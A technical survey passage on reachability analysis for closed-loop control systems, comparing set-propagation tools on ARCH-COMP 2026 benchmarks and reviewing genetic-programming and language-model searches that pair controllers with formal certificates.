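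The pendulum's state also rotates as it spirals towards upright, so its enclosures wrap. The following widths are for the same starting box after 20 steps of 0.1, with sin θ replaced by θ, which is accurate for small leans. Treating the torque as an independent interval widens the range of θ from 0.020 to about 1.04. Substituting the control formula for the torque, but returning to an axis-aligned box after each step, gives a width of 0.070. The true width is 0.010, because the controller brings the trajectories together. The substitution removes most of the error, but in the long run the box still grows by nearly 6% a step while the actual set shrinks by nearly 5%.

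### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope is a set that can turn without wrapping. It consists of all the points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are its generators. A linear step multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix, and this gives the exact image of the set. Adding another zonotope, such as one that bounds an error, just appends its generators to the list.

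The pendulum's starting box has centre (0.2, 0) and generators (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). After one step of 0.1, the generators are close to (0.00995, −0.00102) and (0.00095, 0.00905), and the set is a slightly tilted parallelogram. The factors α₁ and α₂ still stand for the starting angle and speed, so the representation also preserves the dependence on the starting state. For the linearised pendulum, it gives the true width of 0.010 after 20 steps.

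The sine makes the real step slightly nonlinear. One standard method, conservative linearisation, replaces the equations with their tangent at a point near the middle of the set, bounds the difference over the whole set, and adds that bound as new generators. The list of generators therefore grows with every step, and the tool must occasionally shorten it by replacing the least important generators with a few that enclose them, which brings back some wrapping. Users control the trade-off between list length and wrapping through the zonotope order, the number of generators allowed per state variable. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, used an order of 20 on a car model and 400 on a power grid in this year's competition.

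Nonlinear dynamics can also bend a set so that no convex shape, including a zonotope, fits it closely. Polynomial zonotopes can be non-convex because they allow products and powers of the factors, such as α₁α₂ or α₁². CORA supports them for nonlinear systems and uses them for neural controllers.

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. In reachability, the polynomial's variables are the starting state and time, so the model describes where each starting state leads as well as the whole reachable set. Flow*, JuliaReach and Ariadne use Taylor models, and CORA supports them. *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) presents a Python framework for building such methods.

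Qian and Platzer work through one step for the equation x' = x², with starts z between 1 and 1.25 and a step of 1/8. The candidate solution is z + z²t, with a guessed error e of at most 0.125 either way. To check the guess, the tool puts the candidate into the right-hand side of the equation, integrates it and adds the starting value, an operation named after Picard. Only the true solution comes out unchanged. The squared candidate is

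(z + z²t)² + 2(z + z²t)e + e².

Integrating the first term gives the candidate polynomial z + z²t plus the extra terms z³t² + z⁴t³/3. The terms containing e add at most 0.049 or subtract at most 0.047. The result therefore differs from the candidate polynomial by an amount in [−0.047, 0.082], which lies inside the guess. By a fixed-point theorem, every true solution then lies in the enclosure.

The tool can now repeat the calculation starting from the narrower error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) includes this refinement in its Taylor-model step. In the example, a second pass gives the error interval [−0.018, 0.064], while the true error lies between 0 and 0.036.

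At a step of 1/4 in the same example, the true solutions are still finite and within 0.18 of the polynomial, but this way of bounding cannot verify any error interval, however large. The bound on the result grows with the guessed interval and is always larger than it. When this happens, a tool must shorten the step or add a term to the polynomial.

*Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) credits Taylor models with avoiding the wrapping effect "to very high order", because the polynomial carries most of the dependence on the initial state. The error interval is still a box, so wrapping still affects it. Flow* and Ariadne reduce this wrapping by expressing each step's model in coordinates suited to the current set, which Qian and Platzer consider necessary for tight enclosures.

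### Hamilton–Jacobi methods

The reachable set can also be described by a function over the whole state space. Choose a function φ that is at most zero exactly on the starting set, and let it evolve according to

∂φ/∂t + max ∇φ · f(x, w) = 0,

where f gives the closed-loop equations and the maximum is over the allowed disturbances w. At each time t, the states with φ ≤ 0 form the reachable set. The equation handles strong nonlinearity and disturbances without dependency or wrapping errors.

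Solving it normally requires a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 grid points and a system with four state variables needs 100 million. Six variables need 10¹² points, or 8 terabytes for a single time step at eight bytes per value. This rapid growth leads Althoff and colleagues to concentrate on propagating sets. Ordinary grid solvers also approximate φ without a guaranteed error bound, so the result is an estimate of the reachable set rather than a guaranteed over-approximation. For a system with two state variables, the method is still a good way to estimate how much a sound tool can over-approximate the reachable set before verification fails.

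Set propagation scales better with the number of variables, especially for linear systems, where each step maps a zonotope exactly. Althoff's *ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics* lists a vibrating-beam benchmark with 200 to 2,000 state variables. Nonlinear benchmarks have far fewer variables.

### What a formula saves over a network

A closed-form controller can be substituted directly into the plant's equations, as in the pendulum step, but a neural controller is usually too large for that. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop for neural-controlled systems. At each control step, the tool encloses the network's output over the current set, runs an ordinary reachability method on the plant with that output, and passes the resulting set to the next step.

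If the tool encloses the output only as a range, the result is 0.030 instead of 0.020, as in the pendulum example. Early tools that combined plain interval bounds on the network with plant reachability had large errors for this reason. Combining two good tools doesn't necessarily help, because the dependence between state and output is lost when one passes its set to the other, as Trapiello and colleagues point out.

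Newer tools enclose the network as a function of the state. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 carry Taylor models through the network layer by layer. Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools and found that it gave the tightest sets and was the most efficient. CROWN-Reach, the reachability version of the α,β-CROWN verifier, bounds the network between linear functions of the state and combines these bounds with Taylor models from Flow*.

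The pendulum example shows roughly how much of the formula's advantage remains when a network imitates it. Suppose the tool proves that the network's output is within ε of u = −2θ − ω. One step then gives a range for ω about 0.020 + 0.2ε wide. This is nearly the same as the formula's own result at ε = 0.001, but at ε = 0.05 the extra width reaches 0.010, the same as with the range-only method. If the tool keeps the dependencies from step to step, the accumulated error stays bounded because the controller keeps shrinking old errors. On the linearised pendulum, their total effect on the angle settles at about ±1.5ε.

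A closed-form controller avoids both the computation needed to enclose the network and the error ε. The benefit is large if the network is large or the enclosure is loose, but the plant's nonlinearity and the size of the starting set affect both kinds of controller equally. For example, a car's equations of motion contain the sine and cosine of its heading whether the controller is a formula or a network.

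Some formulas also contain the same operations that make networks difficult. Clipping a torque z to ±2 is the same as computing

max(0, z + 2) − max(0, z − 2) − 2,

which is two units of the most common kind of neural network. On a set where the motor is always at its limit, clipping makes the step easier, because the torque is a known constant. The difficulty arises when part of the set is at the limit and part is not. There the tool must either split the set or enclose the kink between straight lines, as it would for a network. A controller with many conditions can produce many such splits. In the spacecraft benchmark described below, a switch that can happen at any moment in a half-hour window produced so many separate sets that Ariadne could not finish.

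### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP published its latest results in July 2026. Geretti and colleagues report on nonlinear systems without neural networks. Two of their benchmarks have closed-form controllers. In one, a car follows a planned path using linear feedback with time-varying gains, and in the other, a spacecraft approaches a station using linear feedback that switches between phases. The table gives times in seconds for four reachability tools, and a dash means the tool produced no result.

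| System | State variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with path-following controller | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Spacecraft with switched controller | 4 | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Enzyme reactions, start within ±0.01 | 7 | 24 | 9.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
| Enzyme reactions, start within ±0.1 | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15 | – | 299 | – | – |

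The car has five state variables, and its reference path adds five more. The power grid has 15 differential equations and 27 algebraic ones, and JuliaReach and Ariadne could not handle the combination.

JuliaReach's times are short, but for the car it proved a weaker property than the benchmark requires. The tool does not support disturbances that vary over time, so its car model assumes that each disturbance is unknown but constant. Qian and Platzer's checker also rejected every JuliaReach certificate they tested, as described in the first section. It is therefore safer to confirm a JuliaReach result with another tool, particularly if the unsafe set is close.

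*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the companion report, covers neural controllers. All the tools ran on the same hardware, on networks with at most a thousand neurons. The times are again in seconds.

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
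| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown |

Neither report tests a formula and a network on the same plant with the same property, so the tables do not directly measure the formula's advantage. They do show that using a network no longer prevents verification by itself, since CORA proved the twelve-state quadrotor's property in half a minute. How a controller is designed can matter more than its size. The two obstacle-avoiding robots have networks of the same shape, but CORA verified the robust one, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster. This suggests scoring candidates in a formula search partly on how easily a tool can enclose them, which the next section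 discusses.

The number of state variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. The docking benchmark has only four, and its plant is linear, yet no tool has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety condition, which is nonlinear in the state variables. The condition caps the spacecraft's speed at a limit that rises with its distance from the target, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares.

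### Step size and splitting

The length of the time step and the size of the sets have the most effect on tightness. A shorter step reduces the error of the polynomial or linear approximation but requires more steps, each of which can add wrapping error. If the controller holds its output constant between updates, a step also has to end whenever the output changes. CORA divided each holding interval of the car benchmark into 20 steps of 0.005 seconds. Systems that mix very fast and very slow processes need far more steps. On a chemical benchmark of this type, JuliaReach took between 33,000 and 320,000 steps to cover 40 seconds.

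The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the starting set's width. Replacing sin θ by its tangent at the middle of [0, 1] gives an error of up to 0.077. Splitting the interval in half reduces the largest error to 0.023. In the enzyme benchmark, a starting range ten times wider made DynIbex's final range for one concentration about 200 times wider, from 0.01 to 2.07, even though the tool had split the larger start 64 times. JuliaReach's final range grew only about tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.031.

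The solution is to cover the starting set with smaller boxes and run the tool on each. If every box passes, the property holds for the whole set. The runs are independent and can be done in parallel, but splitting another variable multiplies their number. CROWN-Reach used 225 boxes for the double pendulum, 1,024 for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard robot, but only 25 for the robustly trained robot.

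Some methods split boxes only where it helps. Everett describes a method for networks that stops splitting a box once its computed range lies within the range covered by the outputs of random samples, because a finer split could not shrink the overall result further. Trapiello and colleagues use the labels of the starting box to find which variable contributes most to the final width, and their program halves the box along that variable. Labels that stand for approximation errors show how much of the width is artificial.

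### Reading an inconclusive result

If the computed set overlaps the unsafe set, the first step is to look for a real violation. CORA begins most neural benchmarks with random simulations. If one breaks the requirement, CORA must still enclose that trajectory with guaranteed bounds, because simulations have numerical errors. The enclosure is tight because it starts from a single state rather than a set. JuliaReach used this method to disprove the property of a more robustly trained double-pendulum controller in 0.4 seconds, starting from the highest value of each variable.

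If no simulated trajectory comes near the unsafe set, the overlap probably comes from the enclosure. A set that becomes much too wide within a few steps usually results from lost dependencies or an initial set that is too large, so simplifying the formula or splitting the initial set should help. If the width grows steadily while the simulated trajectories converge, wrapping is more likely, and a higher zonotope order or a Taylor model is a better choice. In the docking benchmark, CORA's set grew without limit although the simulations looked stable.

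Another tool may also succeed where the first one failed. CORA returned "unknown" for the double pendulum, but the other two tools verified it. For the quadrotor, only JuliaReach failed.

A tool may also prove a property only for a smaller starting set, and a reduction in each variable's range can shrink the set's volume far more. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor's property for starting positions and speeds within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4. With six uncertain variables, that covers one part in 10¹² of the original volume. CORA's proof for a cart-pole used 40% of the required range in each of four variables, or under 3% of the volume.

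### Beyond the horizon

A finite reachability computation can sometimes prove a property for all time. If the equations do not change with time and the reachable set at some later sampling instant lies inside the starting set, the sets computed up to that instant contain every future state. For the linearised pendulum with starting box |θ| ≤ 0.01, |ω| ≤ 0.01, a zonotope calculation puts every trajectory within |θ| ≤ 0.0052 and |ω| ≤ 0.0073 after 20 steps, which completes the proof. A calculation that encloses the set in an axis-aligned box at each step never produces a set inside the starting box, because its boxes keep growing.

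Reachability can also prove convergence from states outside the region certified by a Lyapunov function. For the continuous pendulum controller, a tool can compute the reachable set from initial states outside the proven region V ≤ 1.43. If the entire set lies inside that region at some later time, the Lyapunov certificate guarantees convergence. Althoff and colleagues note that reachable sets often give larger regions of attraction than Lyapunov functions do.

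A certificate sometimes proves safety with less computation than a reachable set. For the enzyme benchmark, the tool PRoTECT found a polynomial barrier function in 4.4 seconds for each starting set, and this function proves safety for all time instead of the required 20 time units. The reachability tools needed between 0.9 and 1,820 seconds for the largest starting set. But PRoTECT accepts only polynomial equations, and it could not handle the car or the switching spacecraft.

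## Putting the proof inside a genetic-programming search

Every method so far starts from a finished controller. The verifier can instead run inside the search, where part of each candidate controller's score depends on whether it can be verified, and each violation the verifier finds becomes a test case for later candidates. Cees Verdier and Manuel Mazo, at Delft University of Technology, built two systems of this kind. One evolves a certificate along with the controller. The other, built with colleagues in Munich, checks each proposed controller with reachable sets.

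### Why proofs fail after the search

Some faults that rule out a proof, such as the 0.27 offset in the 2021 pendulum formula, barely affect simulation scores. A controller may also have the required property only by a small margin. Optimisers tend to push a design to its limits, for instance by letting a trajectory pass as close to an obstacle as the score permits. Even a slight over-approximation then prevents a proof.

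In *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming*, Verdier and Mazo (2018) evolved certificates for five small systems, with ten runs each, to prove that the controlled system reaches a goal set without leaving a safe set. The search succeeded in 49 of the 50 runs. They then tested whether the same certificates also proved that the system stays in the goal set, which the search had not required. This worked for 19 of the 49: four for a linear system, one for a second-order polynomial system, eight for a third-order one, six for a pendulum on a cart, and none for a plain pendulum.

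A failed proof does not show that the system leaves the goal, since a different certificate might prove that it stays. For one of the pendulum solutions, widening the goal's speed range from ±1 to ±1.5 completed the proof. If the search had included the stronger property in its score, it could have looked for a certificate that fit the original range.

### A certificate for reaching a goal safely

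Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, search for the controller and its certificate together. Their certificate, a Lyapunov barrier function, proves that every trajectory from a starting set I reaches a goal set O and remains in a safe set S until it does. For a system that moves continuously, the function V must meet three conditions:

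- V ≤ 0 on I.
- V > 0 on the boundary of S.
- V' ≤ −γ, for some fixed γ > 0, at every state in S where V ≤ 0, except inside O.

As with a barrier function, a trajectory from I cannot reach the boundary of S, because V decreases by at least γ per unit of time while the trajectory is outside the goal. Since S is closed and bounded, V has a minimum m on it, so the trajectory must enter the goal within time −m/γ.

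The goal set must have nonzero size. The third condition does not apply inside it, so the solver does not have to check that condition near the equilibrium.

An example is the pendulum with u = −2θ − ω and the certificate V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω² − 1.42. The safe set is |θ| ≤ 1.1, |ω| ≤ 1.35, the starting set is |θ|, |ω| ≤ 0.6 and the goal is |θ|, |ω| ≤ 0.1. The bound from the Lyapunov section gives V' ≤ −0.49(V + 1.42) wherever V ≤ 0. Outside the goal, V + 1.42 is at least 0.0083, so γ = 0.004 works. The certificate then guarantees that the pendulum reaches the goal within 355 time units, which is a loose bound, since the exponential bound gives about 10.

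Proving that trajectories also stay in the goal O requires a threshold β such that V > β on the boundary of O and V' ≤ −γ also holds in the part of O where V ≥ β. Every trajectory then enters the part of O where V ≤ β and stays there.

The conditions extend to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a switch flipping. Every jump must land in S, and V must fall at each one. A sampled-data controller can be treated the same way by adding the last measured state and the time since the measurement as state variables, so a three-state plant becomes a seven-state system. The exception is a jump where the controller only takes a new reading, when V may stay constant but must not rise.

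### Grammar, score and constants

The user tells the search which formulas it may build by writing a grammar, a set of rewriting rules. Verdier and Mazo's rules for polynomials are:

- A polynomial is a constant times a monomial, or the sum of two polynomials.
- A monomial is a variable, or a variable times a monomial.
- A constant is a random number between −10 and 10.

The search applies the grammar's rules at random until only variables and numbers remain, which gives an expression such as 1.5x₁x₂. Each candidate consists of V and a controller. When the search recombines two candidates, it swaps only branches of the same kind, such as a monomial for a monomial, so the offspring still obey the grammar.

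A candidate's score combines sampled tests with solver results. At each sampled state, the error is the amount by which a condition fails, or zero if it holds. The condition's sampled score is 1/(1 + r), where r is the Euclidean norm of the vector of these errors. Its solver score is 1 if dReal proves the condition and 0 otherwise. Including the jump conditions, there are six conditions, so the total score is the average of twelve scores.

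The score counts a condition only if the candidate satisfies every earlier one at all the samples. Suppose V satisfies the condition on the starting set but fails at two boundary samples, by 0.3 and 0.4. Then r is 0.5, the boundary condition's sampled score is 0.667, and the total is (1 + 0.667)/12 = 0.139, regardless of V'. This ordering makes the search satisfy the conditions on V before it works on the derivative. The solver is slow, so it runs only on candidates that satisfy every condition at all the samples.

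The search stops when the total reaches 1, which means that dReal has proved everything. The score does not reward fast convergence or low control effort, so the search returns the first provable pair it finds, and the controller may be mediocre. Among candidates with equal scores, the search prefers those with fewer and smaller constants.

In every generation, CMA-ES tunes each candidate's constants, usually for 30 rounds, to raise its sampled score, so the genetic operators only have to find the structure. When dReal rejects a candidate, the search adds the returned counterexamples to the sample set. The set starts with 100 states and can gain up to 300 counterexamples, after which new ones replace the oldest.

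dReal may return "delta-sat" even when a condition holds, if the margin is smaller than dReal's tolerance δ. Verdier and Mazo therefore tighten every inequality in the sampled score from f ≤ 0 to f + ε ≤ 0, with ε at least δ. If a candidate meets the tightened inequality everywhere, dReal must return "unsat". With δ = 0.001, a candidate whose worst value of f is −0.0003 satisfies the original condition but still has an error of at least 0.0007, so CMA-ES keeps improving it. If the conditions hold strictly, scaling V up can supply the margin, because multiplying V by ten also multiplies V' by ten while δ stays the same.

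### Results on five systems

The main results table of Verdier and Mazo reports a baseline with a fixed template, consisting of a quadratic V and a linear controller clipped to the input limits. The search therefore used only CMA-ES and counterexamples, so the table does not test genetic programming. It gives means over ten runs on 14 processor cores. The sampled controllers read the state every 0.01 seconds, or every 0.001 seconds for the Lorenz system and the pendulum.

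| System | State variables | Continuous: generations | Continuous: seconds | Sampled: generations | Sampled: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 50 |
| Second-order polynomial | 2 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 107 |
| Lorenz equations with an input | 3 | 2.7 | 13 | solver timed out | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.0 | 34 | none found | – |
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 | 2.9 | 12 | 8.6 | 179 |

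The search solved all five systems with continuous measurements and three with sampled ones. On the sampled Lorenz system, dReal exceeded its 20-second limit for every candidate in a generation, so the search received neither verdicts nor counterexamples. On the sampled pendulum, 200 generations produced no proof. Verdier and Mazo attribute this to conservatism, since their 2018 method, which encloses the motion between readings, had solved both systems. But the two papers print the pendulum's gravity term with opposite signs, so their pendulum results may not be directly comparable.

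One solution for the pendulum on a cart is

V = −14.50 + 23.06x₁² + 11.65x₁x₂ + 17.94x₂²,  u = −11.08x₁ − 9.33x₂,

with x₁ the angle, x₂ the angular velocity and u clipped to ±6. Where V ≤ 0, the raw formula reaches 10.7, so the proof covers states in which the motor is at its limit. At rest the certified set extends to a lean of 45°. The motor cannot hold the pendulum beyond 51°, which leaves any controller little room to do better there. With β = −14.04 the same V also proves that the pendulum stays in the goal, as did the certificates from nine of the ten runs. Adding an unknown acceleration of up to 0.5 in either direction raised the mean time only from 12 to 24 seconds.

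Other methods did worse on this pendulum. SCOTS, a tool that divides the state space into cells, returned nothing after 12 hours. ROCS, a similar tool, took 400 seconds and produced a controller with 26,340 cells.

### Letting the search find the structure

The genetic operators did matter in two of the 2020 experiments. A boost converter is a circuit that raises a voltage by switching rapidly between two modes, and the controller picks whichever mode makes V fall faster. The start and goal sets lie close to the edge of the safe set, so Verdier and Mazo expected a second-order polynomial to be too simple for V. They wrote part of V by hand, as a sum of fractions that grow large near that edge, and let the search evolve a polynomial to add to it. Three of ten runs found a proof, after 104, 115 and 151 generations at about 20 seconds per generation.

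The nonholonomic integrator has two inputs and three states:

x₁' = u₁,  x₂' = u₂,  x₃' = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁.

A theorem by Roger Brockett implies that no continuous state feedback can make the origin asymptotically stable. The grammar allowed linear, polynomial and switching controllers, with both inputs clipped to ±1. Seven of ten runs succeeded, in 20 minutes and 110 generations on average. Six of the controllers switch on the sign of x₃. The seventh is a polynomial, hence continuous:

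u₁ = −0.52x₁ + 1.47x₂x₃,  u₂ = −0.17x₂ − 5.77x₁x₃ + 1.17x₃².

The product terms contribute −(5.77x₁² + 1.47x₂²)x₃ to x₃', which pushes x₃ towards zero whenever x₁ or x₂ is nonzero and the inputs are below their limits. Brockett's theorem does not rule out this controller, because the specification only requires the state to reach a box around the origin, but someone who knew the theorem might never have tried a continuous formula.

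The method also handled a system with hysteresis, whose motion depends on which of two thresholds it last crossed. With a fixed template, the search took 2.4 generations and five seconds on average.

### Specifications with deadlines

A Lyapunov barrier function suits tasks of the form "reach this set and avoid that one", but many tasks have several stages and time limits. In *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues (2020) write such tasks in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how a signal behaves over time. Its main operators are "always between times a and b", "eventually between a and b" and "until".

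Each formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. "Always" takes the smallest value over the time window, "eventually" the largest, and "and" the smaller of its two values. If the requirement is that |x| never exceeds 1 and that x ends at or below 0.2, a trajectory where |x| peaks at 0.7 and x ends at 0.15 has margins of 0.3 and 0.05, so its robustness is 0.05. Robustness gives genetic programming a graded score even when every candidate fails.

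A reachable set contains the states possible at each time, without showing which state leads to which. The method therefore uses earlier work by Roehm and others to translate the formula into one about whole sets. The translation is sound but can reject a good controller. For example, if one trajectory is in a target region only at t = 1 and another only at t = 2, both satisfy "eventually in the region", but the translated formula fails because it requires the whole set to be inside the region at a single step. A finer time grid reduces other losses in the translation but not this one.

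### Simulate, enclose, refine

The search starts from five to ten random pairs of a starting state and a disturbance, and then repeats four steps:

1. Genetic programming evolves controllers to raise the worst robustness over the simulated pairs, while CMA-ES tunes their constants.
2. For each starting state, genetic programming evolves a disturbance, as a formula in time, that makes the robustness as low as possible. If a disturbance breaks the specification, the search returns to step 1.
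3. CORA computes the reachable set of the best controller.
4. A numerical optimiser looks for the worst state in that set. If it finds a violation, the program traces the state back to a starting state, evolves a disturbance for it, replaces the oldest pair with the new one and returns to step 1. If it finds none, dReal has to confirm the result, because the optimiser could have missed a violation.

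The third step uses polynomial zonotopes because they make the tracing possible. In the pendulum step of the previous section, the largest final angle occurs when both factors α₁ and α₂ equal 1. Setting both factors to 1 in the starting box gives θ = 0.21, ω = 0.01, which is the initial state to simulate.

The violating state may exist only because the enclosure is too large. A simulation from the traced start then shows no violation and gives no reason to change the controller. Verdier and colleagues therefore add an artificial error to the simulations. After each reachability run, they adjust its size until the simulated robustness matches the enclosure's. The error makes later candidates satisfy the specification with enough room for the tool's imprecision, much as the margin ε does for dReal.

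To shorten the search, most of the studies impose a structure:

u = u_ff(t) + K(t)(x − x_ref(t)).

Here x_ref is a planned path, u_ff is the input that makes the system follow it when there are no disturbances, and K is a matrix of time-varying gains. Genetic programming evolves u_ff for an initial state in the middle of the initial set, fits x_ref to the simulated result, and then evolves K in the main loop.

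### Car, robot and aircraft

In the car study the state consists of speed, heading and position. The car starts at about 20 metres per second anywhere in a square 40 centimetres wide, and turns left for one second under disturbances. It must finish in a box of 5 by 2 centimetres, with its speed within 0.05 metres per second of 20. In the paper's example, the first controller's reachable set missed this box, and three refinements (rounds of the loop) fixed it. According to the text, most of the ten runs needed about three refinements and one needed 20. The paper's table gives a median of six and a maximum of 19, so the typical run probably needed more than three.

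Adding limits on acceleration and steering raised the median time from 42 to 61 minutes. The specification requires the formula's output to stay within the limits, and the formula contains no clipping because clipping would have made the enclosure harder to compute.

In the path-planning study, a robot modelled as a point with velocity must visit three corners of a 10-by-10 square within 25 seconds without leaving the square. In the aircraft study, an airliner-sized plane descends from 55 metres and must reach the landing conditions between 18 and 20 seconds after the start. Its thrust and angle of attack are limited, and its final sink rate must be at most 0.91 metres per second.

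The journal version, by Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), adds a simplified spacecraft and a line of vehicles that accelerate together. The table covers ten runs per system, except that one run with three vehicles failed. The times exclude the preparation of u_ff and x_ref.

| System | State variables | Refinements: median (range) | Minutes: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 6 (3–19) | 42 (17–204) |
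| Car with input limits | 4 | 5 (2–8) | 61 (28–117) |
| Robot visiting three corners | 4 | 2.5 (1–9) | 24 (14–62) |
| Aircraft landing | 3 | 5 (2–16) | 165 (44–423) |
| Two vehicles | 4 | 2 (1–7) | 9 (3–31) |
| Three vehicles | 6 | 5 (4–8) | 208 (68–399) |
| Spacecraft | 3 | 2.5 (1–24) | 22 (4–378) |

CORA took between 1% and 13% of the running time. Evolving controllers and disturbances took at least 59% in every study except path planning, where the dReal checks took the largest share, 28%. For systems of this size, verification inside the loop takes less time than the search.

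The spacecraft has no imposed reference path. Its inputs drive two angular velocities, and the third changes at the rate x₁x₂. The specification asks for all three to be within 0.2 of zero after five seconds, starting with x₃ between 1 and 2. Eight of the ten runs found the same linear structure, for example

u₁ = −2.06x₁ − 2.23x₃,  u₂ = −2.03x₂ + 2.07x₃.

A positive x₃ makes x₁ negative and x₂ positive, so their product is negative and x₃ falls. A negative x₃ reverses both signs, but the product is still negative, so x₃ moves further from zero. The controller meets its specification but would be unsafe to leave running after the five seconds. The specification doesn't cover that later period, so the search did not select against this behavior.

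### Limits

Neither method guarantees a result, even if a suitable controller exists. A failed run may mean that the grammar excludes every solution, that the search was too short, or that the verifier rejected a good candidate. Verdier and colleagues found a controller in all ten runs of the car, path-planning and aircraft studies, but the longest runs in the table took up to 17 times as long as the median, so the length of a single run is hard to predict.

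The user also supplies more than the specification. Verdier's doctoral thesis, *Formal synthesis of analytic controllers* (2020), covers both systems and describes expert knowledge as optional, but such knowledge played a larger role in the experiments. The boost converter needed a hand-written barrier term and switching rule. For the vehicles, the user provided u_ff, x_ref and the way each controller builds on the one ahead. Verdier and Mazo recommend combining their method with expert knowledge written into the grammar.

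The systems are small, and the largest one solved with reachable sets has six state variables. For four vehicles, which require eight state variables, no run found a controller within 5,000 generations. Dimension may not be the only cause, because a published optimal controller for four vehicles only just meets the specification. Even a controller slightly worse than that one, or an enclosure slightly larger than the true reachable set, would then prevent a proof.

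Competing methods are also faster. A method that computes a separate linear controller for each time interval solved the car problem in about ten seconds. For the aircraft, a cell-based method took about 700 seconds and produced a look-up table with over 2.26 million cells, which takes up 2.87 megabytes, or 0.15 megabytes after compression. The evolved aircraft controller fits in 916 bytes. The journal version acknowledges that tables of this size are not prohibitive and gives more weight to the user's control over the formula's structure, which can make the controller easier to understand.

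The experiments show that a genetic search with a verifier in the loop can produce proved controllers for small systems. Neither paper runs the same search without the verifier and then tries to prove the best controllers, so the experiments do not measure how many more proofs result from verifying during the search than from verifying afterwards. The closest available evidence is the 2018 test of the stronger property.

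### Work since 2021

The direct line of work seems to have ended with the 2022 journal paper. By then Verdier had left for Hardt Hyperloop, a transport company, and the TU Delft publications list shows nothing later from the project. The 2020 paper on hybrid systems is listed there only as an online preprint. Later controllers found by genetic programming, such as those of de Vries and colleagues, have simulation scores but no proofs.

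Other groups kept the loop but replaced genetic programming. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), from a line of tools that use neural networks as certificates, synthesises certificates for both verification and control. *SMC-ES* (2026), the most similar evolutionary method, combines evolution strategies with statistical model checking and is competitive with leading reinforcement-learning methods on standard simulated tasks. Its guarantees are inferred from sampled runs, so they hold with a stated confidence and, unlike a certificate, do not cover every starting state.

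*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs an existing controller. Its program, ReachECO, returns either "unknown" or a controller certified safe for a fixed number of steps or for all time. The completeness theorem assumes an exhaustive search, which the paper calls "largely aspirational". In practice the program relies on heuristics and a time limit, so it is incomplete, as genetic-programming searches are.

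Genetic programming can evolve a certificate and controller as a pair. Similarly, the more recent *BarrierBench* (2025) prompts a language model to write both formulas in a single answer.

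## Controllers and certificates proposed by language models

In most controller searches that use a language model, the model writes programs and the search keeps those that score well in simulation. In a smaller body of work, the model proposes a formula together with a certificate, and the search keeps only what a verifier accepts.

### Programs scored in simulation

In Bosio and Mueller's original method, the language model wrote the whole program, including the numbers in it. Bosio and colleagues instead used an optimiser to choose the numbers, which raised the score on all five of their tasks. The score rose from 533 to 591 on a pendulum swing-up and from 34 to 153 on a simulated four-legged robot. Both papers present the programs as interpretable, but neither proves stability or safety. A proof for the robot would be hard even to set up, because the robot has 36 state variables and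 12 inputs, and the simulator computes the forces between feet and ground numerically, so there is no short closed-loop equation to give to a solver.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, evolved programs that land a simulated spacecraft. The craft has eight state variables, two of which record whether each leg touches the ground, and the program fires one of three engines or none. The best program, which has 59 lines, succeeded (scored at least 200) in 70% of runs, compared with 60% for a neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The network had the higher average score, 214 compared with 144. The search scored each program over ten runs, and if the success rates also come from ten runs, they differ by only one landing.

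Guo and colleagues write that such programs can be "directly inspected, modified, and formally verified", but they do not state or prove any property. Their own results rule out the most obvious one, that the controller succeeds from every starting state. Hu, Tong and colleagues, whose multimodal search adds video of the controller's runs to the model's feedback, also call their controllers verifiable but report scores and no proofs.

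### Proofs about the program alone

Siboni and colleagues went further by auditing their steel-rolling programs automatically. A slab passes between rollers up to 25 times, and before each pass the program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The audit translates each program into formulas for the solver Z3 and tries to prove 11 properties for all inputs within stated ranges. Whatever Z3 cannot handle is tested on 207 inputs, most of them random. The table gives the results across all 174 programs for the six properties most relevant here.

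| Property | Proved | Refuted by Z3 | Left to tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass never goes beyond the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pass stays within the reduction limit | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reduction is never negative | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction is monotone in thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Waiting time is monotone in grain size | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Rolling speed is monotone in force | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |

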